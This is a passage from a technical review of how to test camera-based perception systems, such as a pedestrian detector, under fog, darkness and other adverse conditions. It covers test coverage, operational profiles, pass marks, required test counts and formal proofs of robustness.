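The first rule is convincing because it holds whatever the pilot or the system does, but the second is weaker. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is below the other one and descending. The two are moving apart, but they may start to converge if the network wrongly advises a climb. A test should find out whether the network ever gives such advice, and the rule removes the cells where that could happen. The reduction from 55 million cells to 192,000 matters more than the 60%, because even a ratio of 1 would establish complete coverage only for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, and it would not separate the cases by previous advice.

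VerticalCAS receives these variables as numbers, not images. One of its cells spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, so any two situations in it are nearly the same. Images from the same camera cell can differ far more, so one test represents a VerticalCAS cell much better than a camera cell. Even for VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues point out that the system may still behave wrongly in a covered cell, which is only one that somebody has tested.

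In the first step, distance and visibility should stay separate parameters for the car camera, even though fog dims a pedestrian according to the ratio between them. A pedestrian 10 m away in 100 m visibility has the same contrast as one 50 m away in 500 m visibility, but the first is about 283 pixels tall and the second 57. Grouping the parameters would hide this important difference. In the third step, the rule limiting blur in bright light could reduce the grid to 11,875 cells. Reaching a ratio of 1 on those cells is easy with computed images and practically impossible with recorded ones.

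### Representative coverage

Complete coverage gives every combination of conditions the same weight, although some occur every day and others once in ten years. The operational profile describes how often each combination occurs in use. Without it, testers can't predict how often the system will fail.

In Wiesbrock's example of the cat and dog classifier, the testers who measured 94% and 86% could both have found the true figure for Germany by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by the real proportions:

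0.571 × 95% + 0.429 × 85% ≈ 90.7%.

He therefore criticizes combinatorial testing, because a covering array is designed to combine features evenly and so contains roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted cats, and of black and yellowish dogs. Animals in Germany don't come in those proportions, so the share of tests the classifier passes doesn't estimate its accuracy there. He reports that in experiments with colleagues on a simple example, even a rough statistical model of the domain worked much better than combinatorial selection.

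For the car camera, the difference can be large. The following figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Condition | Share of encounters with pedestrians | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 74% | 1% | 0.74 points |
| Clear night | 24% | 3% | 0.72 points |
| Foggy day | 1% | 5% | 0.05 points |
| Foggy night | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points |

In use, the detector misses 1.9% of pedestrians. A test set with equal numbers of images from the four conditions would give a miss rate of about 12%.

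A team could combine weather records with traffic counts to work out how often each combination of conditions occurs, but six parameters with five levels each would require 15,625 such figures. Wiesbrock proposes a shortcut called a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology here is a structured list of the things and properties that can occur in the domain. The modeller adds how often each level of a property occurs overall and roughly how the properties depend on each other. An algorithm then computes a probability for every combination. In his railway example, the modeller enters the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines and notes that faster lines tend to have straighter sections. The program can then generate random tracks in which tight curves are common on urban lines and rare on high-speed ones.

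Estimating how often conditions occur together is worth the effort. In the table above, a quarter of encounters take place at night and 2% in fog. A team that multiplied the two would expect foggy nights in 0.5% of encounters, which is half the true share, and would therefore also underestimate by half how many pedestrians the detector misses on foggy nights.

### Rare dangerous cells or honest failure rates?

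The two approaches seem to contradict each other. Stefani and colleagues want every possible cell tested, however unlikely it is, and note that a statistical model doesn't reduce the number of cells to test. Wiesbrock considers combinatorial results invalid until someone relates them to real-world frequencies.

Random sampling from an operational profile can hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose the detector in the table missed every pedestrian on foggy nights. The overall miss rate would rise only from 1.9% to 2.5%, and a team with a limit of 3% would still approve it. Rarer conditions may not appear in the sample at all. If a combination makes up 0.1% of encounters, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. The operational profile can also be wrong, or accurate only for a different place. In a foggy river valley, foggy nights might make up 10% of encounters,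 and a 40% miss rate on those nights would contribute 4 points to the overall miss rate.

A team that gives every combination of conditions equal weight may spend months improving the detector for full sun, dense fog and heavy shaking combined, while it gets slightly worse on ordinary evenings. This could cause more injuries than it prevents. Stefani and colleagues concede that equal weights can direct effort towards improbable conditions.

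Complete coverage helps testers find out whether the detector fails badly in any condition, while a representative sample lets them estimate how often it will fail in use. Because these aims are different, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and EASA's phrase includes both requirements.

Wiesbrock gives an example in which meeting a requirement on average isn't enough. A system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on railway tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million people with dark skin. If both groups are equally large, the average miss rate just about meets the requirement, although the system fails it for half the population. He concludes that the requirement has to hold for each group separately, and that the tester should fix the group and draw all other properties at their usual frequencies. To test foggy nights, the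 tester can likewise fix visibility and light, then draw rain, blur, clothing and everything else as they occur on real foggy nights.

A team can also get both answers from one set of tests. If it measures the miss rate mᵢ in every cell i, and pᵢ is that cell's share of encounters, the overall miss rate is

m = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.

When the profile changes, for example because the car goes on sale in the river valley, the team only has to replace the shares. Wiesbrock describes this way of reusing old results, which mainly requires that every class with a non-negligible share contain tests. The full grid of computed images meets this requirement, but a 25-test array covers only 0.16% of the cells, so it can't supply the miss rates the formula needs.

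### Predicting the untested combinations

A full grid over ten parameters has 9.8 million cells, which is impractical to test if each cell needs many images or a simulated drive. Arif and colleagues developed a program that runs only the simple combinations and predicts the results of the others.

The user chooses the perturbations and their severity levels, with 0 meaning no change. The program then runs every test in which at most two perturbations are active, records whether the network was right on each altered image, and trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on the results. Each tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as "is the blur above level 2?", and the forest averages their predictions. The user can then ask for the expected score under any set of conditions, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 with blur at 1".

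With three perturbations at six levels each, there are 216 combinations. The program runs the 91 in which at most two perturbations are active and predicts the results for the other 125. It also saves work within each test by feeding in images in batches of 100 and stopping once the score settles. Across four image tasks and one language task, the average score predicted for a region was typically within 7 percentage points of the true one, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. Choosing the simpler combinations first also gave better predictions than choosing the same number at random.

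The average error is less reassuring for the region that matters most, where all three perturbations had a severity of 3 or more. The program had run no tests there, and its error reached almost 11 points on one of the tasks. The predictions for the driving detector were good on average, but they may not be as good for fog at night. The detector was tested on 1,000 city images with changes only in scale, contrast, position and brightness, and Arif and colleagues suggest that predictions are easiest where combined changes have little effect.

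The random forest also can't predict a score below the lowest one in its training data, because it averages the outcomes of past tests. If no pair of conditions brings the detector's score below 60%, the forest will predict at least 60% for every triple, including one where the true score is 10%.

For the car camera, if the easiest distance, 10 m, counts as "no change", a foggy night with a pedestrian 50 m away has three active perturbations, and the forest's training data doesn't include it. The team can avoid this by using 50 m as the baseline distance in all tests, so that the dangerous case needs only two perturbations, fog and darkness. It can also add some tests with three active perturbations, which Arif and colleagues found to improve the predictions. With six parameters, each with one easy level and four harder ones, there are 265 tests of up to two perturbations and 1,545 of up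 to three. With ten such parameters, there are 761 and 8,441. The experiments stopped at four simultaneous perturbations, so nobody has yet shown that the predictions hold for six or ten.

### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. For the car camera, it could start in a cell where the detector's confidence is fairly low and test the neighbouring cells, at most 12 of them (one level up or down for each parameter). It would then move to the neighbour with the lowest confidence and repeat. Going from the easiest corner of the grid to the hardest takes at most 24 moves, and therefore fewer than 300 tests. Confidence works better than hits and misses alone because it shows which direction makes detection harder before the detector fails.

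Such a search can get stuck in a cell whose neighbours are all easier, while a harder cell lies further away. Restarting from several cells reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The tests of a three-way array make good starting points because they are spread over the whole grid.

Sahu and Carlan apply the same idea to the collection of test data. They borrow their standard from conventional software testing, where a good test can reveal a defect. They add images that fill a gap in the data, and count the new images as useful if the measured performance drops. They did this for a program that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway tracks in images, and both scored worse on the extended test sets.

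The scores fell because the process favours difficult images, not because either program had become worse, so the new scores don't estimate how often the programs fail in use. The same applies to any search for failures. If 60 of 200 tests end in a miss, we can't conclude that the detector has a miss rate of 30%, because the search was designed to find failures. A search that finds none is also weak evidence of safety, as it may not have tested the conditions where the detector fails.

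Once developers retrain the detector on images where it failed, good results on those images prove little. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, so that the developer needs a new, independent one. A team that plans to search for failures should therefore set aside a separate collection of recordings before it starts.

### A plan for the car camera

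The choice depends on what the team needs to know and how much each test costs.

| What the team wants to know | Which tests to choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a listed condition in which the detector fails? | Every possible cell, or a three-way array if tests are expensive | No failure rate without an operational profile |
| How often will it fail in use? | A random sample that follows the operational profile | Few or no examples of rare conditions |
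| What can it expect in millions of cells? | All tests of one or two conditions, some of three, and a prediction for the rest | Least reliable where several severe conditions meet |
| Where does it fail worst? | An adaptive search | No failure rate, and no proof of safety if it finds nothing |

For the car camera, computed images are cheap, so the team doesn't need to rely on a covering array or on predictions there. A reasonable plan would be:

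1. Set aside a collection of real recordings that follows the operational profile, and use it neither for searching nor for retraining.
2. Run the full grid of 15,625 cells on computed images. Keep the doubtful combinations, but mark the ones that probably never occur. How many images each cell needs depends on the pass mark.
3. List the worst cells, whatever their share of encounters. Then weight all the cells by the operational profile to estimate the overall miss rate.
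4. Search around the worst cells at values between the levels, such as 130 m visibility and 40 lux, to find out where the detector starts to fail.
5. Repeat a small selection with a real camera on a test track, using a covering array with the impossible combinations ruled out in advance.
6. Run the final version of the detector on the recordings from step 1, and compare its miss rate with the estimate from step 3.

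The track tests can take fewer runs than the array sizes suggest. A car driving towards a dummy records all five distances in a single run, so the array only has to combine the other five parameters. Twenty-five runs then cover every pair of values of those parameters at every distance, including a foggy night with the dummy 50 m away. At one run an hour, they take about three days. Ruling out impossible combinations may add a few runs.

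A large gap between the two miss rates in step 6 would mean that the profile is wrong, that the computed images are too easy or too hard, or that something outside the six parameters is causing failures. The team can narrow down the cause by sorting the recordings into the same cells. If the miss rates agree within each cell, the profile is wrong. If they differ mainly in the foggy cells, the fog mapping is the first thing to check.

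## Measuring performance and setting pass marks

Running the full grid gives the team a list of hits and misses for every cell. To turn that list into a statement such as "works down to 200 m visibility", the team has to decide what counts as a failure, decide how many failures it will accept, and run enough tests to trust the result.

### Reading a limit from a curve

The basic result is a curve of performance against one operating parameter, measured in its physical unit. In an example with invented figures, a team varies only the visibility, keeping the pedestrian at 50 m and the light at 1,000 lux. It uses the same 600 recordings, each showing a different pedestrian, at every visibility level, and has decided beforehand to accept a miss rate of at most 5%.

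| Visibility | Missed, out of 600 | Miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 m | 7 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 500 m | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 200 m | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 100 m | 120 | 20% | 23% |

At 200 m the measured miss rate is below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6%. These tests therefore support a limit of 500 m. With four times as many recordings and the same 4% miss rate, the upper bound would fall to 4.7%, and the team could claim a limit of 200 m for the same detector.

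The curve holds only for the values the team kept fixed. At 10 lux the detector might fail at 500 m, and it might never fail for a pedestrian 10 m away. Averaging the curve over all distances would make the limit too optimistic for the pedestrian at 50 m. Levy Birkental and colleagues split their drone results by apparent size for a similar reason. They also repeated the test on small drones with larger input images, because shrinking an image before detection can cause losses that look like the effect of fog. If the detector in the example shrinks its images from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, a pedestrian at 50 m is only 19 pixels tall before any fog is added.

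The levels also have to cover the range where performance changes. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* used visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m, partly to find the point where perception begins to degrade. If a detector already performs worse at 75 m than in clear air, these three levels can't locate that point.

*Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026), a study of ships in haze, calibrates detection performance against visibility, then uses that relationship to convert performance into visibility. This gives the benefit of a haze-removal program in metres, which can be compared with the visibility thresholds that shipping uses. The conversion works only if each level of performance corresponds to a single visibility.

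### One score can hide two kinds of mistake

Many studies set their pass mark on a combined score. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested three vehicle detectors on 7,481 street photographs with computed fog, darkness, rain and snow. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65, where

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of vehicles found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of vehicles missed. With 1,000 vehicles, a detector scores 0.65 if it finds them all but raises about 1,080 false alarms, or if it raises no false alarms but misses about 520 vehicles. These detectors are very different for a braking system, so the car camera needs separate pass marks for misses and false alarms. The team should measure both at the score threshold that the car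 will use.

Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear weather. This works for comparing detectors, but it isn't based on what driving requires. The choice also strongly affects the results. RT-DETR-L scored 0.699 in clear weather and passed 489 of the 4,201 weather settings, but with a pass mark of 0.70 it would have failed even in clear weather.

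A team that replaces its detector has to measure the limits again, because one detector's limits do not reliably predict whether another will pass. YOLO11s had the best score in clear weather, 0.782, and passed the most settings, 3,007. But in fog equivalent to about 100 m visibility, combined with the darkest setting, it scored 0.643 and was the only one of the three detectors to fail. When Li and colleagues used one detector's limits to predict whether another would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the second detector's own measurements.

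### The average first failure

Some testers look for the weakest disturbance that causes a failure. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, take an image x and add, say, fog at strength i, from 0 (none) to 1 (the program's maximum). The first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the detector's output no longer matches its output on the original image:

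FFC(x) = the smallest i for which M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x).

Here M is the detector and φ is the program that adds the fog. Two outputs match if they have the same object class and their boxes overlap enough. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean of FFC(x) over all test images.

Researchers tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from a general photo collection, under fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. Faster R-CNN had an average AFFC of 71.9% across the seven conditions, compared with 43.5% for YOLOv11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2.

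In fog alone, Faster R-CNN first failed at an average strength of 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu infer that it can be expected to fail in fog above that strength. This is much too generous as a safety limit, because an average of 70% means that the detector failed on many images earlier. They report a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog. If Faster R-CNN's first failures had the same spread and followed a bell curve, it would already have failed on one image in 20 at a strength of 29%. They suggest taking the standard deviation into account, but it would be simpler to report the strength at which the detector has failed on 5% of the images. The average is 50% both for a detector that fails on every image at 50% and for one that fails on half of them immediately and on the rest only at 100%.

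Averaging over conditions causes a similar problem, because it can hide a decline in one condition. Each condition therefore needs its own pass mark. In another experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that find traffic cones for a driverless racing car. Extra training on synthetic weather and on more pictures of orange cones raised the overall AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the figure for sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, however, the original detector scored 72.4%, higher than any retrained version.

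The AFFC defines failure as a change in the detector's answer, whether or not the original answer was right, so a detector that misses a pedestrian both in clear air and in fog has not failed. The experiments also covered only the object that the detector recognised best in each image, which in a street scene is more likely to be a large car nearby than a pedestrian 50 m away.

This may explain why two studies rank the same kinds of detector differently. Faster R-CNN does far better than YOLOv11s on AFFC, but in Li and colleagues' tests YOLO11s passed 769 settings that Faster R-CNN failed, while Faster R-CNN passed only 28 that YOLO11s failed. Faster R-CNN's best answer may be very stable while its answers as a whole are less accurate. The studies also used different images and weather programs, so their results don't contradict each other.

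Even a well-measured AFFC needs more work before it can serve as an operating limit. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that someone still has to convert fog strength into visibility and rain strength into millimetres per hour. Separate figures for fog and rain also don't establish which combinations of the two are safe.

### Failures that disappear again

Pettersen and Zhu searched for the first failure by raising the strength in steps of 2.5%, which takes up to 40 runs per image. A binary search needs about six runs. It tests the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the result changes from pass to fail, and repeats. It finds the first failure only if the detector, once it fails, keeps failing as conditions get worse.

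Suppose a detector fails between 10% and 15%, and again at 60% and above. A binary search tests 50%, where the detector passes, and so discards everything below that. After five more tests it reports 60%. The step-by-step search finds the failure at 10% on its fourth test, though it could still miss a failure that occurs only between two steps.

Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether object detectors fail steadily in this sense, and their own results give reason for doubt. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then gradually climbed back. They blame the snow program, since four different detectors are unlikely to share such an odd weakness. That seems right, but then the low AFFC values for snow (15.1% for YOLOv11s and 19.3% for YOLOv5s) may reflect the program more than the effect of snow itself.

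Randomness in the mapping can produce the same pattern. If the program draws new raindrops at every rain rate, a drop may cover the pedestrian at 5 mm/h but not at 7.5 mm/h. Li and colleagues avoid this by fixing a set of particles for each photograph and showing more of them as the rain or snow gets heavier.

The team testing the car camera has only five levels per parameter, so it should run them all instead of using a binary search. The same applies when it looks for the exact limit between 200 and 100 m. Testing every 10 m takes nine more runs per recording and would reveal a detector that fails at 170 m and recovers at 150 m. *PerturbationDrive* can't reveal a recovery in its simplest simulator mode, because that mode raises the perturbation strength until the first failure and then moves on to the next perturbation.

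### If a person can see it

A pass mark needs a justification from outside the test. A group centred on the University of Toronto bases its pass mark on human vision, reasoning that if people can still recognise an object after a change, the system should too.

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues distinguish two kinds of requirement. Under an invariant requirement, an output must stay the same when the picture changes. For example, if noise is added, the detector should report the same objects in the same places. Under an equivariant requirement, an output must change along with the picture. If a pedestrian moves up 29 pixels because the camera has tilted, the box must also move up 29 pixels, while the class must stay "pedestrian".

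One test ran the detector YOLOv4 on a street picture with slight noise added (a variance of 0.001). An automatic measure of visibility rated the noise as invisible, but it caused the detector to mistake a sign for a traffic light. The detector also found a car that it had missed without the noise. Strictly, this correction also violates the invariant requirement because the answer changed. This is a reason to check answers against the ground truth and not only against earlier answers.

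The automatic measure was a poor substitute for human judgement. It classed noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the only scale on which the example makes sense, that is a standard deviation of about 66 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, which anybody would notice.

In later work, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) recruited about 2,000 participants online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked whether it contained a car. The study tested eight kinds of change to the pictures, including frost, defocus and noise.

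1. Measure how much each change degrades the picture, on a scale called Δv. It runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost).
2. Sort the pictures by Δv and find the point where people's accuracy drops significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84.
3. Require the network's accuracy on frosted pictures up to that point to be no lower than its accuracy on the originals.

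A variant counts how often the answer stays the same instead of how often it is right, so it needs no labels. Its threshold for frost was 0.91.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail even if it performed well. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was right on 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of the noisy ones. To pass, a network's drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the uncertainty of that drop had to be zero or less. ResNet50's uncertainty was 0.61 percentage points. At that uncertainty, it would have failed even with no errors on the noisy pictures (−0.47 + 1.00 = 0.53). Larger drops are more informative, such as the fall from 99.4% to 91.3% for a network called RLAT, tested on a collection of tiny pictures under changes of contrast that people tolerated.

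*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 14 kinds of change and 7,718 participants. It plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for each network. No network matched people over the whole range, although a few were slightly better at some strengths. The method fits curves that can only fall as Δv increases, so it would smooth away the kind of temporary failure that causes a binary search to give the wrong answer.

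### People and networks fail differently

An obvious objection to a human standard is that human vision is a poor guide to what confuses a network. Shen and colleagues found that several types of noise affected people in much the same way but affected networks differently, so human results on one type can't be used to assume that networks will handle the others alike. YOLOv4's trouble with faint noise also supports this objection.

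This objection is strong against using people to predict where a network will fail, but weaker against using them to decide where it must not fail. The network must detect a pedestrian whom any driver would see, even if the scene is difficult for the network to process.

But the human standard has gaps. It compares a network with itself, so a network that is bad on clear pictures can pass by being equally bad on altered ones. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that meets the requirement because it is right on a third of the pictures both before and after a change of brightness. The standard also stops applying where people fail. On a foggy night, when noise hides the outline of a dark coat, a person may not see the pedestrian either, but the car could still hit them. The thresholds also depend on the pictures. The frost threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the collection of tiny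 pictures, so a team can't copy either figure for a car camera.

For the car camera, the team could show people the computed images at each visibility level and record how often they find the pedestrian at 50 m. The detector should also succeed at the levels where people do. If people fail at a level, the team has to exclude that condition, slow the car down or add another sensor. The team has to base the acceptable miss rate on what the car does with the detections.

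### From missed frames to missed stops

The example car travels at 50 km/h, must detect a pedestrian 50 m away and needs 38 m to stop. That leaves 12 m, which the car covers in 0.86 seconds while its camera takes about 26 pictures. The car can still stop in time if it misses the pedestrian in one of these pictures, but not if it misses the pedestrian in all 26.

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one picture will probably miss them in the next, because the coat, the hedge behind it and the fog are still there. A run of 26 misses is therefore likely to be more common than once in about 67 million encounters, the rate expected if each miss were independent and had a probability of 50%. The team should set the pass mark per encounter, for example as the share of pedestrians not yet detected when the car is 38 m away.

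Testing on single pictures can give misleading results in other ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues catalogued 38 kinds of perturbation and tested 32 of them at two levels. At the component level, they ran SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on recorded frames and measured how well its regions overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the system level, they had another network, DAVE-2, steer a car and control its speed in two driving simulators, and counted the drives it completed. The figures are averages over five perturbation strengths.

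| Perturbation | Overlap score, SegFormer | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Snow hardly affected the overlap score but stopped most drives in one simulator. Impulse noise lowered the overlap score the most, yet almost every drive still succeeded. A team that ranked these perturbations by component results would have prioritized impulse noise, even though snow caused more drives to fail.

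A good component score doesn't guarantee safe driving, but SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between component-level and system-level results. To isolate it, a tester would have to run the same network on recordings and in a moving car. The system-level results also depend on the simulator, since DAVE-2 did far worse in snow in one simulator than in the other.

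Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the experiments with PerturbationDrive, which can alter stored pictures or a simulator's live camera feed. Its strength levels are also based on human judgement. Three assessors increased each static effect until they could no longer tell how to drive, and the strongest level is just below that point. A person could therefore still have driven in the snow that stopped DAVE-2. In live tests, the program must also alter each picture quickly. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per picture when only 33 were available, and that delay alone could have caused a crash.

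### A small average and many changed paths

*Lost in Fog* shows that an average error can hide large changes in a driving system's plans. The study tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains it in words, on 1,996 recorded scenarios. In clear conditions, the planned path was on average 2.00 m from the path actually driven, and heavy fog increased this error by only 0.09 m. Yet in 47.3% of the scenarios, the paths planned in fog and in clear air differed by more than 5 m.

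Both figures can be true because a changed path may lie closer to the real one or further away, so the gains and losses partly cancel out in the average. The losses matter most for a safety assessment, so the team should report both the average and the number of paths that got much worse.

The paper describes deviations of 5 m as enough to leave a lane, but its formula squares the differences at all 64 points of the path, adds them up and takes the square root. A total of 5 m then corresponds to a typical difference of 5/√64 ≈ 0.6 m per point. Other figures in the paper support this reading. The clear and disturbed paths are each about 2 m from the real one on average, so they can't be much more than 4 m apart on average, but the mean deviation over all eight disturbances is about 10 m. A sideways shift of 0.6 m can matter in a narrow lane, but it isn't a lane change, and part of the difference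 may come from speed rather than sideways position.

The study also lacks a baseline. The weakest noise changed the average error by only 0.01 m but moved 18.8% of the paths by more than 5 m in total. The effect of heavy fog is therefore better described as a rise from about 19% to 47% in the share of paths that move this far. The study also used recordings, so a bad plan couldn't lead the car into a worse position and a worse next picture.

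The result also can't be plotted against visibility in metres, because the strengths of the two fog settings don't match their stated visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m. If the light setting does correspond to 500 m, the heavy one corresponds to about 214 m. If the heavy setting does correspond to 100 m, the light one corresponds to about 233 m. A developer therefore couldn't tell from these figures whether the planner copes with 200 m visibility.

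### How many tests are enough

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. To show that it is below 5%, the tester needs 59. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 tests to support the 0.1% claim, and with two failures about 6,300.

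Results from small groups support only weak claims. *Lost in Fog* includes 14 left turns, and even a perfect record on them would be compatible with a true failure rate of 19%. The study sensibly leaves such small groups out of its detailed analysis.

For the car camera, running 3,000 tests in each of 15,625 cells means about 47 million tests. A computer processing 100 images per second would finish them in five and a half days, while a test track running one test an hour for 2,000 working hours a year would take more than 23,000 years.

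A detector must be much better than the limit to be likely to pass a test that permits no failures. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the team allows, would have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate would have to be about 0.0035%. A team that expects a few failures should plan a larger test and fix the permitted number of failures in advance.

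The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately, so if 1,000 cells had a failure rate just above 0.1%, about 50 of them would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 15,625 cells at once, the team would need roughly 12,650 failure-free tests per cell, or about 200 million in total. It makes more sense to reserve the strictest pass mark for the cells that matter most and to retest any that passed narrowly.

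### Why copies of one picture don't count

The calculation requires independent tests, and large test counts most often mislead when the tests are not independent. For example, a team could generate 3,000 foggy versions of one photograph of a pedestrian, each with slightly different noise. If the detector finds this pedestrian easily, it will pass nearly all 3,000 tests, but the team will have learned almost nothing about how well it detects other pedestrians.

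Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If a test has n images in groups of m copies, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two copies from the same group, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Take 30 photographs with 100 copies each and a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 images are worth about 59, so a test without failures supports a failure rate below 5% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation is unknown, the cautious choice is to count only the 30 photographs, which support a rate below about 10%.

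Published totals can also include many versions of the same scene. Pettersen and Zhu generated 57,400 altered images, which matches 200 photographs (100 for each experiment) under seven conditions at 41 strengths. For claims about how detectors behave on new scenes, the relevant number is much closer to 200. The 15,968 pairs of clear and disturbed plans in *Lost in Fog* come from 1,996 scenarios.

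Li and colleagues tested a method for predicting a detector's limits for new pictures. Their 6,676 pictures came from only 40 drives, and pictures from one drive share the road, the light and often the same cars. They handled this well by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random, instead of single pictures, and recalculating the result each time to estimate the uncertainty. Four extra measurements per picture raised the method's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 4.8).

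For the car camera, this means collecting about 3,000 clear recordings of different pedestrians in different places. The team can reuse all of them in every cell, because the claim about each cell is still based on 3,000 separate people. Reuse also makes cells easier to compare, since only the conditions differ. But any gap in the collection affects every cell. For example, if none of the recordings shows a person in a wheelchair, none of the 47 million images will either.

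## Proving that a system holds over a whole range of a condition

Tests check a detector only at chosen levels, however many recordings a team uses, so passes at 200 m and 100 m visibility leave the values in between untested. *DeepCert*, a 2021 method that simulates haze by blending a picture with a single colour, gives an example. A network recognised a truck in a clear picture, classified it as a car at a haze strength of 0.0723, was right again at 0.18, and classified it as a bird at 0.365. A search by testing reported 0.365 as the first failure, and only a proof tool found the one at 0.0723.

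A proof covers every value of a parameter in an interval. This is feasible because varying one parameter traces only a curve through the space of possible inputs. As haze thickens, all pixels move together towards the haze colour, so a single number identifies each image on the curve. Even a small norm ball contains far more images than this curve.

### Haze as a query to a solver

For a given picture, the haze formula is linear in the strength ε, because the pixel values and the haze colour C are constants. Many networks consist of linear steps and one simple non-linear step, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A solver can reason exactly about both. *DeepCert* gives a solver called Marabou four conditions:

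1. 0 ≤ ε ≤ p, where p is the strongest haze in the range.
2. x'ᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εC for every pixel value i.
3. y = N(x'), where y contains the network's scores for all classes.
4. yⱼ ≥ y_c for at least one wrong class j, where c is the correct class.

The last condition describes a failure, so if the solver finds values that meet all four, they include a haze strength at which the network fails. The tester can then look at the picture with that much haze. If no such values exist, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the correct class has the highest score at every ε from 0 to p.

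A toy network shows how the solver reaches its answer. The network receives a bright pixel at 0.9 and a dark one at 0.1, and it reports a sign if ReLU(bright − dark − 0.2) is greater than 0.1. Haze reduces the difference between the pixels to 0.8(1 − ε). The solver considers two cases. If the ReLU's input is negative, ε is above 0.75 and the network misses the sign. Otherwise, the network misses the sign when 0.8(1 − ε) − 0.2 ≤ 0.1, which means ε is at least 0.625. For p = 0.6, both cases contradict the first condition, so the query is unsatisfiable. For p = 0.7, the solver could return ε = 0.65 as a counterexample.

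A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Solvers rule out many of these cases early, but the number of cases is why exact proofs have mostly involved small networks.

*DeepCert* ran the solver on 30 pictures of one type of German speed-limit sign, each 32 by 32 pixels. The two small networks, 1A and 1B, classified 82% and 85% of unaltered signs correctly. On picture 4, 1A tolerated a change of 0.002 in every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 1B tolerated 0.006, but 1A tolerated more haze, up to 0.623 compared with 0.525 for 1B. These pixel changes are about half a grey level and one and a half grey levels out of 255, so neither is much use for judging robustness to weather. On another picture, both networks tolerated the same pixel change, but 1A tolerated twice as much haze.

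The haze model does not account for depth, but this matters little for a cropped sign. If the sign was 30 m away and C matched the colour of the fog, a haze value of 0.623 would correspond to a visibility of about 92 m, and 0.525 to about 121 m.

For all 30 signs, testing found the same limits as the solver. The truck, which comes from a second set of 30 pictures, is the only disagreement that *DeepCert* reports. Testing at fine steps is therefore usually reliable, but it can't identify the exceptions.

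### Listing every distinct picture

Pei and colleagues obtained their guarantees for rotation and brightness without a solver, using a program called VeriVis. They call a network f locally safe for a picture x if

P(f(T(x; c))) is true for every c in the range.

Here T is the transformation, c is its parameter, and P is a check, such as whether the network's top prediction is the same as for the original image x. Because pixel values are whole numbers, a finite list of values of c, called critical values, is enough to produce every distinct image, and VeriVis runs the network on each of these images.

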